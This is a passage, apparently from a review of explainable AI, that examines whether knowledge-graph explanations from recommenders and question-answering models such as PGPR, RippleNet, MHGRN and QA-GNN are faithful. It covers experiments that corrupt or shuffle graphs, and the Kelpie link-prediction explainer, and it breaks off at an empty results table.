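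On the film graph, the program starts at the user and might give the link to Interstellar a probability of 0.5. From Interstellar it gives Nolan 0.6, and from Nolan it gives Dunkirk 0.4. It can't return to Interstellar because it has already visited that film. The probability of the whole path is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.12. If the user's score for Dunkirk is 1.8 and the highest score for any film is 2.0, the reward is 1.8 / 2.0, or 0.9.

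After training, PGPR explores many paths for each user, and some of them end at the same item. Suppose a second path, with a probability of 0.05, runs from Interstellar to Dunkirk through Hans Zimmer, who wrote the music for both. PGPR shows the user the more probable path, through Nolan. It then ranks the items by reward, which depends only on the user and the item at the end of the path, so Dunkirk gets 0.9 by either route. If someone deleted the triple (Christopher Nolan, directed, Dunkirk) without retraining the model, Dunkirk would keep its score and the user would see the path through Zimmer instead.

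The construction therefore guarantees that every link in the path is in the graph and that the search reached the item that way. In Xian and colleagues' tests on Amazon beauty products, the search found an average of 37 products per user out of 12,101, so it excluded more than 99 per cent of the catalogue. The embeddings then ranked these products. They had also narrowed the choice of links and supplied the rewards used to train the search. Xian and colleagues write that their explanations "directly reflect how the decisions are generated", which is true of the shortlist but not of the order within it.

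Surveys have been less careful about this distinction. Guo, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Knowledge Graph-Based Recommender Systems*, write that path-based methods "naturally bring interpretability into the recommendation process". A path is easier to read than an embedding, but PGPR uses embeddings to choose every step of the path, and the explanation doesn't show why it selected Nolan over the other links from Interstellar.

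If designers list the permitted path patterns in advance, users will see only the kinds of reason that the designers thought of. *Graph Reasoning for Explainable Cold Start Recommendation* (2024) reports that PGPR's reward relies on hand-defined patterns, such as user–film–director–film. Defining them takes time and expert knowledge, and may be infeasible for long paths.

PGPR was more accurate than all seven systems in Xian and colleagues' main comparison on each of four Amazon datasets. They also mention that the system by Ai and colleagues, which looks for paths only after making its recommendations, did slightly better than PGPR. Limiting recommendations to products at the end of a path may have slightly reduced PGPR's accuracy, though the two systems differ in other ways too.

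### Attention over neighbours

RippleNet, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) present in *RippleNet*, doesn't choose a single path. It predicts the probability that a user will click on an item by combining many triples at once. It first collects the triples that start from items the user has already chosen, then the triples that start where those end, and so on for a few hops. For each triple, it computes a weight:

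pᵢ = exp(vᵀRᵢhᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(vᵀRⱼhⱼ)

Here, v is the embedding of the candidate item, hᵢ is the embedding of the triple's head entity, and Rᵢ is a matrix for its relation. The numerator is large when the candidate resembles the head entity with respect to that relation. Dividing by the sum over all triples in the same hop makes the weights add up to one.

RippleNet then takes the weighted sum of the tail entities' embeddings, o = Σᵢ pᵢtᵢ. For the second hop, it repeats the calculation with o in place of v. It adds the results from all the hops to get the user's embedding u, takes the dot product of u and v, and converts it to a probability.

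Wang, Zhang and colleagues explain a recommendation by following the heavily weighted triples from the user's history to the item. For example, they suggest that a user who watched *Forrest Gump* might get a recommendation for *Back to the Future* because Robert Zemeckis directed both.

A large weight, however, is not the same as a large contribution. The weight depends on the head and the relation, but RippleNet adds up the tails. If there is only one hop, a triple's contribution to the total is its weight multiplied by the match between its tail and the candidate, pᵢ(tᵢ · v). The following invented figures show how a model might score Dunkirk for a user who liked Interstellar:

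| Triple | Weight | Match between tail and Dunkirk | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Interstellar, directed by, Christopher Nolan) | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| (Interstellar, music by, Hans Zimmer) | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| (Interstellar, genre, science fiction) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The total is 0.52, which gives a probability of 0.63. Nolan has by far the largest weight, but most of the total comes from Zimmer, so anyone who ranked causes by weight would pick the wrong triple. Deleting the triple about Nolan would raise Dunkirk's probability to 0.82, because the other two weights would rise to 0.67 and 0.33 to keep their sum at one, and the total would rise to 1.5. Deleting the triple about Zimmer would reduce the total to 0.15 and the probability to 0.54.

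The formula always gives two triples with the same head and relation the same weight, because it doesn't use the tail. For example, (Christopher Nolan, directed, Dunkirk) has the same weight as (Christopher Nolan, directed, Tenet), even when Dunkirk is the candidate. The weights therefore can't show that the last link of a path mattered more than its alternatives.

For a single hop, a system could avoid the first problem by reporting contributions instead of weights. This is harder with two hops, because the first hop's result also changes the weights in the second. LightGCN's scores are easier to split into contributions because it doesn't compute new weights for each candidate.

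Wang, Zhang and colleagues illustrate their explanations with one randomly chosen reader of Bing News. The candidate story was about police and a dead gunman, and the model gave heavy weight to links running from "Navy SEAL" through "Special Forces" and "Gun" to "Police". This path looks reasonable, but the researchers did not test whether removing the links changed the prediction.

Some of their other results give reason for doubt. They measured accuracy on film ratings by AUC, the probability that the model scores a film the user liked above one from the comparison set. AUC was 0.916 with one hop, 0.919 with two, 0.915 with three and 0.918 with four. A path from one film to another through a shared director takes two hops, so the model did almost as well without the links that complete such paths. A more direct test is to corrupt RippleNet's graph and see whether accuracy falls.

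### Guarantees for networks that average

Researchers can get a stronger guarantee from a graph neural network if they simplify it. In *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, Morris and Horrocks (2025) studied networks that give equal weight to all of a node's neighbours of the same type, without attention, and whose learned weights cannot be negative. They proved that every prediction such a network makes can be explained by a sound rule, meaning that the network will make the same prediction whenever the rule's conditions hold, in any data.

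The rule describes everything around the entity that the network can take into account. In a dataset about universities, these rules had 25 conditions on average, and a search for simpler rules reduced the average to 11.

Such a rule states what is enough for a prediction, but some of its conditions may be irrelevant. Morris and Horrocks found networks that had learned to label everything as a publication. For these networks, the rule "anything with an author is a publication" is sound, although having an author makes no difference. A search for shorter rules found the real one, which has no conditions. This rule is faithful to the networks, and its absurdity reveals a fault that their accuracy would not have, since they had performed well on the test data.

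A rule can be proven sound and still be uninformative. *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (2025) lists sound rules for a related type of network, and one of them is that if a word is similar to itself, then it is similar to itself.

Morris and Horrocks also compared their networks with versions that could use negative weights. Ruling out negative weights reduced accuracy on the university data from 97.1 to 91.5 per cent, but raised it from 75.2 to 93.4 per cent on a set of facts from the web. They suggest that the restriction sometimes helps by stopping a network from fitting its training data too closely. As with MMDRUM, the effect of making a model explainable depended heavily on the data.

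### Constraints from an ontology

A constraint applies to the answers a model may give. If an ontology states that every right lung is a lung, a program that labels medical images should never report a right lung and no lung. One way to ensure this is to add a rule to the model's output. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2020), in *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks*, take the highest score among a class and all its subclasses:

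final score for lung = max(score for lung, score for right lung)

Suppose the network gives "right lung" a score of 0.7 and "lung" 0.4. The rule raises "lung" to 0.7 and leaves "right lung" unchanged. Because "lung" can never score below "right lung", the system can't report "right lung" without "lung", whatever threshold it uses for reporting labels. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz prove that this consistency holds for any hierarchy of classes and any network.

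Another method satisfies the same constraint by lowering "right lung" to 0.4. If the system reports every label that scores at least 0.5, the first method reports both labels and the second reports neither. The ontology permits both outcomes, so it can't explain either. The answer depended on which method the designers chose and on the network's original scores, which came from the image.

The output rule does supply one genuine reason for a prediction. When "lung" gets its final score from "right lung", the system can report that. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz call this delegating the prediction. The explanation doesn't cover why "right lung" got its own score, which is what a doctor would most want to know.

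A model can give consistent answers while reasoning badly. For example, a network might give an image of a left lung a score of 0.3 for "right lung" and 0.1 for "lung". The output rule raises "lung" to 0.3. The correct answers are yes for "lung" and no for "right lung", but ordinary training would increase the score for "right lung" because the score for "lung" came from it. The network would learn to label left lungs as right lungs, and every answer would still satisfy the ontology.

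Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz therefore changed the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, so that it pushes the score for "right lung" down and the score for "lung" up. In a test on artificial data, this raised their main accuracy measure from 0.938 to 0.974. A follow-up paper, *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (2021), stresses that designers who change the output rule should also change how they train the network.

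Designers can also leave the output alone and put the constraint itself into the loss. Eiter and colleagues describe a group of methods that build logical constraints into the training of graph embeddings in this way, including one from 2026. For the lung example, a simple version would be:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × max(0, score for right lung − score for lung)

The number λ sets how much a violation matters. If "right lung" scores 0.7, "lung" scores 0.4 and λ = 2, the penalty is 2 × 0.3, or 0.6. Training can reduce it by raising the score for "lung", lowering the score for "right lung" or both, and the penalty is zero once "lung" scores at least as high as "right lung". It is zero whether both labels score 0.9 or both score 0.1, so it does not help the model choose between these answers.

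A penalty also guarantees less than an output rule. It discourages violations on the training images, but the network may still give "right lung" 0.6 and "lung" 0.5 for a new image. An output rule would correct that, as would constrained decoding, which blocks forbidden continuations while a language model generates text. The penalty applies only during training, so an explanation that cites it describes how the network learned, not how it labelled a particular image.

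## Experiments that corrupt, swap or remove the graph

A model's design shows which facts could affect a prediction. To test whether they do, researchers alter the graph and measure the change in accuracy. In some experiments, accuracy hardly changed even when every fact was false, while in others the graph's benefit disappeared. The result depends on what the researchers altered and whether they retrained the model afterwards.

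### Corrupting every fact after training

Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, trained four models with true graphs. They then fixed the models' learned values, altered every triple and tested the models again. Two models, RN and MHGRN, answer multiple-choice questions using ConceptNet. The other two, KGCN and RippleNet, recommend music and films. All four use attention, and their designers present the most heavily weighted parts of the graph as explanations.

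The researchers altered the graphs in five ways:

- Relation swapping exchanges the relations of two triples. For example, (Interstellar, directed by, Christopher Nolan) could become (Interstellar, genre, Christopher Nolan).
- Relation replacement gives a triple the relation that a separate scoring program considers least likely for those two entities.
- Edge rewiring keeps the head and the relation but changes the tail to an entity that had no link to the head, as in (Interstellar, directed by, Paris).
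- Edge deletion removes triples until only ten are left in the whole graph.
- Learned relation replacement also substitutes implausible relations, but a program trained by reinforcement learning chooses them. It earns a higher reward when the model's predictions stay accurate.

The table shows some of the results, averaged over three runs. The figures for questions are percentages of correct answers, and those for films are AUC multiplied by 100.

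| Graph | MHGRN, OpenBookQA | MHGRN, CommonsenseQA | RippleNet, MovieLens-20M | KGCN, MovieLens-20M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True graph | 68.0 | 57.2 | 97.46 | 96.62 |
| Relations swapped | 67.3 | 53.4 | 97.46 | 96.62 |
| Relations replaced | 67.6 | 52.2 | 97.45 | 96.50 |
| Links rewired | 67.0 | 52.2 | 93.42 | 96.24 |
| All but ten facts deleted | 67.6 | 51.0 | 90.22 | 90.36 |
| Learned replacement | 67.7 | 55.5 | 97.25 | 96.53 |
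| No graph (a separate model) | 62.0 | 53.4 | 91.30 | 91.30 |

On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, MHGRN scored six points more than a model without a graph. It kept at least five of those points under every corruption, even when almost no facts were left. Raman and colleagues also replaced the whole graph embedding with zeros, and accuracy was still 66.4 per cent. So most of the six points did not come from facts the model looked up when it answered. The model without a graph is a separate model, and the two may differ for other reasons, for instance because training alongside a graph component may have changed what MHGRN's text component learned.

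CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge, gave the opposite result. The four simple corruptions brought MHGRN down to about the level of the model without a graph, or below it. Replacing the relations in 60 per cent of the triples was enough to erase the gain from using the graph. CommonsenseQA's questions are based on ConceptNet, so the graph is more likely to contain relevant facts, which may be why corrupting it did more harm.

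With the learned corruption, MHGRN kept a little over half of the gain on CommonsenseQA. It still depended on the names of relations, because the whole gain disappeared under the simple replacement, which used about equally implausible names. The learned corruption was a search for wrong names that still worked, and the ones it found carried information for the model even though they no longer made sense to people. People who read a path explanation, however, will take the names in their ordinary sense.

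The recommender results include a test that RippleNet's developers did not run. Swapping the relations had no effect on RippleNet's performance to two decimal places, but rewiring the links removed about two thirds of its advantage over the model without a graph. Its performance therefore depended on which entities were linked, and very little on what the links meant. Suppose RippleNet recommends Dunkirk, and the explanation given is that Nolan directed both it and Interstellar. The link through Nolan may have contributed, but the model would probably have made the same recommendation if the graph had listed him as a genre instead of a director.

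KGCN depended even less on the facts. When the researchers gave each entity random neighbours, its AUC on MovieLens fell only from 96.62 to 96.21, compared with 91.30 for the model without a graph. Over 90 per cent of the gain from the true graph therefore remained when the neighbours were random. Someone who compared only the true graph with no graph would have attributed the whole gain, more than five points, to the facts.

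### Counting links instead of reading them

*GNN is a Counter?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021, a different group from the developers of RippleNet) offers one explanation of how a graph can improve accuracy even if its facts don't serve as reasons. The team trained several question-answering models with a procedure that removes any learned values the model can do without. In MHGRN and QA-GNN, a similar model, it removed almost all of the layer that processes the entities' starting embeddings, which tell the model what concept each entity stands for. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 71.1 to 72.7 per cent for MHGRN and from 73.4 to 73.6 per cent for QA-GNN. The types of the links were much harder to remove.

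Wang and colleagues then built a much simpler model that turns each link's type into a single number and adds up the numbers across the graph. Its graph component has about 3,000 learned values, compared with 2.8 million in QA-GNN's, and the model was more accurate than the complex models on both CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA. Even passing a plain count of each kind of link through a small network worked about as well as the complex models.

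For a question about what kind of store a merchant who sells produce would have, a model that counts links may score "market" above "shop" because ConceptNet has more links of the right types between "market" and the words in the question. It would give the same score to any other answer with the same pattern of links. If the system then displays a path from "merchant" to "market", the path is true and the model did count its links, but the meaning of the path did not affect the choice. A faithful explanation would report the number and types of the links, which few users would find helpful.

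### How people rated the paths

Raman and colleagues also asked three people to rate paths from MHGRN, using the true graph and the graph with learned corruption. For each graph, they sampled 30 questions that the model had answered correctly. The raters saw the path with the highest attention weight for each answer option and judged whether it made sense (readability) and whether it was relevant to the question and answer (usability). The researchers took the majority view and reported averages on a scale from 0 to 1.

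| Graph | Readability, CommonsenseQA | Usability, CommonsenseQA | Readability, OpenBookQA | Usability, OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True graph | 0.360 | 0.081 | 0.357 | 0.111 |
| Learned corruption | 0.353 | 0.115 | 0.199 | 0.100 |

The paths scored badly even when every triple came from the true graph. On CommonsenseQA, raters found the corrupted paths about as readable as the true ones and slightly more usable. In one question, a man chose not to print his cards because he wanted to be more personal. The true graph gave a sensible path, in which "print" is the opposite of "handwritten". In the corrupted path, "print" does not desire "handwritten", and raters gave it zero for both readability and usability.

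These ratings measure plausibility, so they can't show whether the paths were faithful, and they are weak evidence even of plausibility. The raters agreed only slightly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.19, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is complete agreement. They also saw a path for every answer option, so most of the paths led to wrong answers. A path to a wrong answer may rightly look irrelevant, which probably lowered the usability scores. Even so, the results don't support the surveys' assumption that people will understand a path because its links have names.

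### Giving each question another question's graph

Aglionby and Teufel tested the same issue by giving QA-GNN and MHGRN irrelevant graphs. Both models process text with a language model, RoBERTa-Large, and the graph with a separate component. A small network then scores the answer from the concatenated text and graph embeddings, so the text alone can determine the score.

Text also enters the graph component. MHGRN uses the text embedding to decide how much weight to give each path. QA-GNN adds the text embedding to the graph as an extra node, so information from the text spreads along the links and mixes with the facts. This makes QA-GNN's graph embedding harder to interpret, because it may include conclusions the language model had already reached.

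The researchers shuffled the subgraphs between questions, so that a question about a merchant might come with facts about cards. They trained each model ten times with the correct subgraphs and ten times with shuffled ones. QA-GNN's average accuracy on CommonsenseQA was 70.26 per cent with the correct subgraphs and 69.72 per cent with the shuffled ones. On OpenBookQA, its accuracy was higher with the shuffled subgraphs. None of the four differences for the unmodified models was statistically significant.

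They then made two changes that forced the models to rely more on the graph. They removed the direct connection between the text embedding and the final score, and then also froze the language model so that it could not learn the task.

| Model | CommonsenseQA, own graph | CommonsenseQA, another question's graph | OpenBookQA, own graph | OpenBookQA, another question's graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
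| QA-GNN, unmodified | 70.26 | 69.72 | 62.98 | 65.24 |
| QA-GNN, no direct text | 64.68 | 60.68 | 52.36 | 53.66 |
| QA-GNN, no direct text, language model frozen | 30.46 | 19.50 | 40.70 | 25.26 |
| MHGRN, unmodified | 69.71 | 69.07 | 65.98 | 65.50 |
| MHGRN, no direct text | 24.66 | 19.64 | 42.56 | 31.96 |
| MHGRN, no direct text, language model frozen | 24.45 | 19.76 | 41.04 | 36.00 |

With both changes, QA-GNN's answers did depend on having the right graph, but its accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell by almost 40 points. MHGRN lost 45 points from the first change alone. The paper gives 25 per cent as the score for guessing on both datasets, but CommonsenseQA has five options, so guessing there would score 20 per cent. MHGRN's 24.66 is therefore slightly better than guessing, and its score with the wrong graphs is about the same as guessing.

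As with DRUM and MMDRUM, the comparison shows how much accuracy a model loses when a restriction makes its explanations more faithful, and here the loss is very large. The results on OpenBookQA are less certain because some of the altered models varied greatly between training runs. For example, MHGRN's accuracy with wrong graphs and no direct text had a standard deviation of 13 points.

The results on CommonsenseQA differ from those of Raman and colleagues, who found that simple corruptions erased MHGRN's gain, but the two experiments tested different things. Raman and colleagues used a frozen model, which had learned to use the true graph and couldn't adjust when the facts became false. Aglionby and Teufel trained a new model for each condition, and a model given irrelevant graphs throughout training can learn to ignore them. Their text component was also stronger, and a stronger language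 model has already learned more of the facts that a graph could supply. In *SALKG* (Chan, Xu and colleagues, 2021), RoBERTa-Large without a graph averaged 69.7 per cent on CommonsenseQA, while the smaller language model that Raman and colleagues used averaged 53.1.

Published results differ on how much the graph helps. Chan and colleagues found that adding MHGRN to RoBERTa-Large raised its accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 69.7 to 73.1 per cent, averaged over three runs. Aglionby and Teufel got 69.7 per cent for the same combination, averaged over ten runs. If the graph sometimes adds three or four points, explanations need not be unfaithful for every question, but the text must still account for most of the right answers.

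### A reply that trains the graph component to agree

Zhai, Zubiaga and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanation Through Deep Alignment in Commonsense Question Answering*, accept that the graph components of these models have too little influence, but argue that better training can fix this without reducing accuracy. They measure the graph's influence by disconnecting the text from a trained model and calculating how often its answer stays the same. On CommonsenseQA, the answer stayed the same for 39.8 per cent of questions with QA-GNN, 51.0 per cent with MHGRN and 40.7 per cent with GreaseLM, a model that mixes text and graph more thoroughly.

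Their method, LKDA, adds a penalty to the loss during training:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × J(P, Q)

P is the set of probabilities that the full model gives to the possible answers, and Q is the set it gives with the text disconnected. J measures how far apart they are. If A is the average of P and Q, the version with equal weights is:

J(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/A) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/A)

For example, suppose the full model gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the model without text gives them 0.2 and 0.8. Then A is 0.5 for both answers, and J is about 0.19. If both models give 0.8 and 0.2, J is zero. Training therefore pushes the graph component to reach the same answer as the full model.

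After this training, the two versions agreed on 98.7 per cent of CommonsenseQA test questions for QA-GNN, 98.0 for GreaseLM and 95.0 for MHGRN. Accuracy on that dataset stayed within 0.1 points of the original models'. On OpenBookQA, accuracy rose from 70.4 to 80.0 per cent for QA-GNN and from 71.6 to 82.4 for GreaseLM, but fell from 67.4 to 66.6 for MHGRN. These results show that models of this type can keep most of their accuracy when the graph component determines their answers.

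These results are weaker evidence about whether the facts in the graph matter. The penalty rewards agreement between the two versions, however the graph component achieves it. The component could do so by only counting links, or by receiving information about the text by another route. Zhai and colleagues removed parts of the graph in order of attention weight, and accuracy fell faster than when they removed parts at random. But they did not report accuracy when each question is given another question's graph. If accuracy stayed high in that test, the high agreement would not show that the facts were the reasons for the answers.

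The paper's comparison with earlier work also appears to contain an error. Six of the eight agreement scores it lists for the models that Aglionby and Teufel altered match those models' published accuracy. Agreement is the share of answers that stay the same, not the share that are correct, so these figures can't show that LKDA is more faithful than the earlier changes.

### Recommenders without their graphs

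The largest experiment on recommenders is *KG4RecEval*, in which Zhang and colleagues tested ten models on four datasets covering films, music and two collections of books. They removed the graph, made facts false or deleted them, and trained the models again each time. To compare the effects, they defined a measure called KGER:

KGER = (accuracy with true graph − accuracy with altered graph) / (Δ × accuracy with true graph)

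KGER is the fall in accuracy divided by Δ, the share of true facts removed or made false, so small and large changes to the graph can be compared. Accuracy is normally measured by mean reciprocal rank. A positive KGER means that the true graph helped, and a negative one means that the model did better without it. When half of the facts in one book graph were false, a model called CFKG had a KGER of 0.156, so its accuracy had fallen by 0.5 × 0.156, or 7.8 per cent.

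CFKG is the recommender by Ai and colleagues that explained an iPad recommendation by the user's Apple purchases. It produced the most striking result of the study. On Last.FM, a music dataset, its mean reciprocal rank was 0.558 with the true graph and 0.790 when the researchers replaced the graph with a record of which users had listened to which artists. Since this removed all of the original facts, Δ is 1:

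KGER = (0.558 − 0.790) / (1 × 0.558) = −0.416

CFKG also did better with this replacement graph on the other three datasets, though by smaller margins. On one of the book datasets, eight of the ten models did better with it.

However, the replacement graph also adds triples that repeat the user choices CFKG already learns from. Zhang and colleagues also tried a graph in which each item has a single link, to itself. With that graph, CFKG scored 0.538 on Last.FM, slightly less than with the true graph, and the KGER was +0.036. Much of the improvement to 0.790 must therefore have come from the added triples about users, and little or none from removing the facts about music.

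The overall result also depends on what replaces the true graph. Across 40 combinations of model and dataset, the true graph did better than the record of users' choices in 21, and better than the graph of self-links in 28, with two ties. Many of the differences are tiny, but the comparison with self-links is more favorable to knowledge graphs and is arguably the fairer test of what the facts contribute.

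Some models clearly benefited from the graph. On MovieLens-1M, KGIN scored 0.750 with the true graph, 0.739 with the record of choices and 0.652 with self-links. The corresponding scores for KGRec were 0.672, 0.533 and 0.363. But a model that depends heavily on a graph can still be less accurate than one that hardly needs it. KGRec's 0.672 was the lowest score of any model with the true graph on that dataset, while CFKG reached 0.734 with no facts about films.

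KGIN was also the only model whose accuracy fell consistently on all four datasets as more facts became false. The other nine stayed between 87 and about 102 per cent of their original accuracy. When all the facts were false, KTUP lost only 0.3 per cent of its accuracy on average. KGRec lost accuracy steadily as the researchers deleted facts, while the accuracy of most of the others rose and fell without a clear pattern.

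Designers often add graphs to help with new users, about whom a system knows little. To simulate this, Zhang and colleagues left only one, three or five choices in the training data for some users. The graph had more influence on these users' recommendations, but the direction of the effect varied. When all the facts were false, CFKG's accuracy fell by 25 per cent on one book dataset, while RippleNet's rose by 7.3 per cent on the other. Results varied most for Last.FM, which the researchers attributed to its few recorded choices, so individual figures for that dataset are unreliable.

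### Later tests of the same recommenders

In *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025) did not reproduce KGIN's original result on Amazon books, although they used the code and settings its developers had published. Recall, the share of the items a user chose that appear in the top 20 recommendations, was 0.143, compared with 0.168 in the original paper. A simple method that recommends items similar to those a user has already chosen, with no knowledge graph, reached 0.164.

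Shehzad and colleagues found that information from the test set had leaked into the training set for 17,290 of 23,566 users in the developers' version of the Last.FM data. After they corrected the leak, simple methods beat KGIN on that dataset as well. They did not alter the facts in KGIN's graph, so their results are compatible with its positive KGER. Together, the two studies suggest that KGIN uses its graph but that other systems can do as well or better without one.

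Park, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Nodes Benefit Equally from Knowledge Graphs?*, report results more favourable to knowledge graphs. They compared 13 earlier recommenders that use knowledge graphs with LightGCN, which uses only users' choices, on nearly the same four datasets as KG4RecEval. By recall in the top ten, three of the 13 beat LightGCN on Last.FM, five on MovieLens, six on Amazon books and 11 on Book-Crossing. Book-Crossing has only about two recorded choices per user, so a knowledge graph has more to add. KGIN beat LightGCN on all four datasets.

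Park and colleagues gave every model embeddings of the same length, 64 numbers, to make the comparison fair. Shehzad and colleagues call this practice methodologically wrong, because the best length differs between models and the choice of length can change the results drastically. The ranking of models may therefore partly reflect which ones work well at that length.

Park and colleagues also argue that the graph helps some users and items more than others, even within one dataset. Their system, AdaKG, slightly disturbs the embeddings learned from users' choices. If a user's embedding moves a long way, the evidence from other people's choices is unstable, so the system gives more weight to the graph for that user. AdaKG had the highest recall on three of the datasets and came second on Book-Crossing. This supports the idea that an average effect near zero can hide benefits for some users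 and harm to others.

### From unchanged accuracy to an unfaithful explanation

Raman and colleagues conclude only that their results raise doubts about the explanations. Aglionby and Teufel conclude that explanations taken from the graph component are unfaithful to the whole model. They reason that if accuracy stays the same when the facts change, the predictions didn't depend on the facts, so a path made of those facts can't be the reason for a prediction. This inference is often reasonable, but it can fail in several ways.

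Retraining is the most serious difficulty. Suppose a film recommender relies on the graph's facts about Nolan to recommend Dunkirk. Researchers replace those facts with false ones and retrain the system, which now learns to recommend Dunkirk from other viewers' choices. Accuracy stays the same, even though the original system's explanation was faithful. The experiment shows only that the system didn't need the graph to do well. Both the shuffled-graph test and KG4RecEval involved retraining, so they are better evidence about the value of the graph than about the explanations of any particular model.

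Testing a frozen model avoids this problem, but the model may do badly on a corrupted graph because the graph looks unlike anything in its training data, not because it has lost useful facts. When nearly all the facts in its graph were deleted, RippleNet's AUC on Last.FM fell to 45.98, which is worse than chance and well below the 50.75 of the model without a graph. A drop in accuracy may therefore exaggerate how much a frozen model relied on true facts. An unfamiliar graph cannot account for a frozen model's accuracy staying the same, as MHGRN's nearly did on OpenBookQA, so that result is the strongest evidence against the explanations.

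Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual predictions. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly with the true graph. With a corrupted graph, it gets 10 of those wrong and 10 others right. Its accuracy is still 70 per cent, but at least 20 answers depended on the graph. The agreement measure used by Zhai and colleagues would detect this, because it compares the answers one by one.

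Chan and colleagues provide some evidence that such differences are common. On OpenBookQA, a small language model scored 53.6 per cent alone and 53.2 per cent with MHGRN. They then used the correct answers to combine the two, taking each option's score from whichever model had judged that option better. The combination scored 70.6 per cent. That score exaggerates the difference, because the combination can be right when both models are wrong, and two models may disagree for reasons unrelated to the graph. But it shows that models with nearly equal average scores can give different answers to the same questions.

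This objection has limits. If true facts are useful, corrupting them should turn more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. Accuracy would stay the same only if the facts had misled the model about as often as they helped it. That is possible, but it would give little reason to trust explanations based on those facts.

Another problem is that several facts may support the same prediction. If a recommender can reach Dunkirk through either Nolan or Zimmer, deleting one path may change nothing, even if the model was using it. This matters in tests that delete only some of the facts, but it can't explain results from tests that corrupt every triple unless the text or users' choices contain the same information as the graph. In that case, the model may have used both sources, and an explanation that mentions only the graph is incomplete.

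A fall in accuracy shows that a model used something in the graph, but not that it used the path shown as its explanation. The model might have counted links or used other facts. Accuracy and faithfulness can also change separately in language models that receive triples as text. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) reports that replacing irrelevant triples with ones from unrelated topics left accuracy flat but lowered a measure of faithfulness from 0.914 to 0.888.

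## Explanations computed after the prediction, and how they are scored

Corrupting a whole graph shows whether a model relies on true facts, but people who receive an explanation usually want to know about one prediction. A post-hoc explainer identifies a few facts or a concept as the reason for that prediction. Researchers can test the explanation by changing only those facts or that concept.

Two kinds of methods use knowledge graphs to explain predictions after they are made. Link-prediction explainers look for the known triples that led a model to predict a missing one. Concept-labelling methods use an ontology's vocabulary to describe the inputs that a classifier, often an image classifier, treats alike.

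### How Kelpie finds the facts behind a prediction

Once trained, a model such as TransE predicts from its embeddings without using the triples, so nobody can see directly which facts a prediction depends on. Some early explainers searched the graph instead, including the one in *Interaction Embeddings for Prediction and Explanation in Knowledge Graphs* (2019), which counts similar cases. Rossi, Firmani and colleagues point out in *Explaining Link Prediction Systems based on Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2022) that this method uses the model only to narrow the search.

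Rossi and colleagues built Kelpie to find the training facts that made a prediction possible. It produces two kinds of explanation:

- A necessary explanation is the smallest set of facts about the head entity whose removal, followed by retraining, makes the model rank a different answer first.
- A sufficient explanation is the smallest set of facts about the head entity that makes the model give the same answer for other entities when someone copies the facts to them.

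Retraining the model for every possible set of facts would take far too long, so Kelpie uses a shortcut with three steps. First, it keeps only the 20 facts that look most promising, based on the distance in the graph between the other entity in the fact and the predicted answer. If the prediction is that Barack Obama's nationality is USA, the fact that he was president of the USA has distance 0. His birth in Honolulu has distance 1, because one link joins Honolulu to the USA.

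Kelpie estimates the effect of removing a set of facts about an entity. It adds two fictitious copies of the entity to the trained model, one with all the entity's facts and one without the facts under test, and trains only the copies' embeddings. It scores the relevance of those facts by how many places lower the answer ranks for the second copy than for the first. Comparing two copies, rather than a copy with the original, cancels some of the random variation that training introduces.

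Third, it searches for the smallest set with a large enough effect. It tries single facts, then sets of two, three and four. Within each size, it starts with the sets whose facts had the highest average relevance on their own. If no set has a large enough effect, it returns the best one it found.

Rossi and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts that Penarth is in Wales. The graph also places Penarth in South Wales, Glamorgan and the Vale of Glamorgan. They found that removing only the South Wales fact had no effect, but removing all three overturned the prediction. The ranks below are invented to show how the calculation works.

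| Facts removed | Rank of Wales | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | – |
| South Wales | 1 | 0 |
| Glamorgan | 1 | 0 |
| Vale of Glamorgan | 1 | 0 |
| South Wales and Glamorgan | 2 | 1 |
| All three | 9 | 8 |

A method that tests one fact at a time would rate all three as irrelevant. Under the definition above, removing South Wales and Glamorgan is enough, because Wales no longer comes first. But Rossi and colleagues usually require a drop of more than five places, so Kelpie would go on to the set of three. The example also shows a weakness in the search order. Each fact has a relevance of zero on its own, so averaging these scores doesn't place combinations of them ahead of others.

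For a sufficient explanation, Kelpie copies the facts to ten random entities that the model does not already give the same answer. It calculates the following for each entity and takes the average:

relevance = (rank before − rank after) / (rank before − 1)

Suppose the USA is 41st among the possible nationalities of Xi Jinping. After Kelpie adds the false fact that he is president of the USA, the USA rises to third. The relevance is (41 − 3)/(41 − 1), or 0.95. Kelpie accepts an average relevance of 0.9, so it can accept an explanation that does not bring the answer to first place.

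The first step could make explanations less faithful, because it relies on the graph and not on the model. Rossi and colleagues say that an explanation such as "Obama is left-handed" would reveal that a model had learned a spurious correlation. But if an entity has hundreds of facts, the filter may discard such a fact before Kelpie tests it. Rossi and colleagues found that keeping 20 facts worked well in practice. Barile, d'Amato and Fanizzi (2024) note that researchers have since recognised problems with the filtering.

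### What happened when researchers removed the facts

Rossi and colleagues tested Kelpie with three models on five graphs. For each combination, they took 100 correct predictions and found a necessary explanation for each. They then removed all the explanations from the training data at once and retrained the model. For ComplEx, the most accurate of the three models, the table shows the percentage of predictions that no longer ranked first after retraining.

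| Method | Facts per explanation | FB15k | WN18 | FB15k-237 | WN18RR | YAGO3-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
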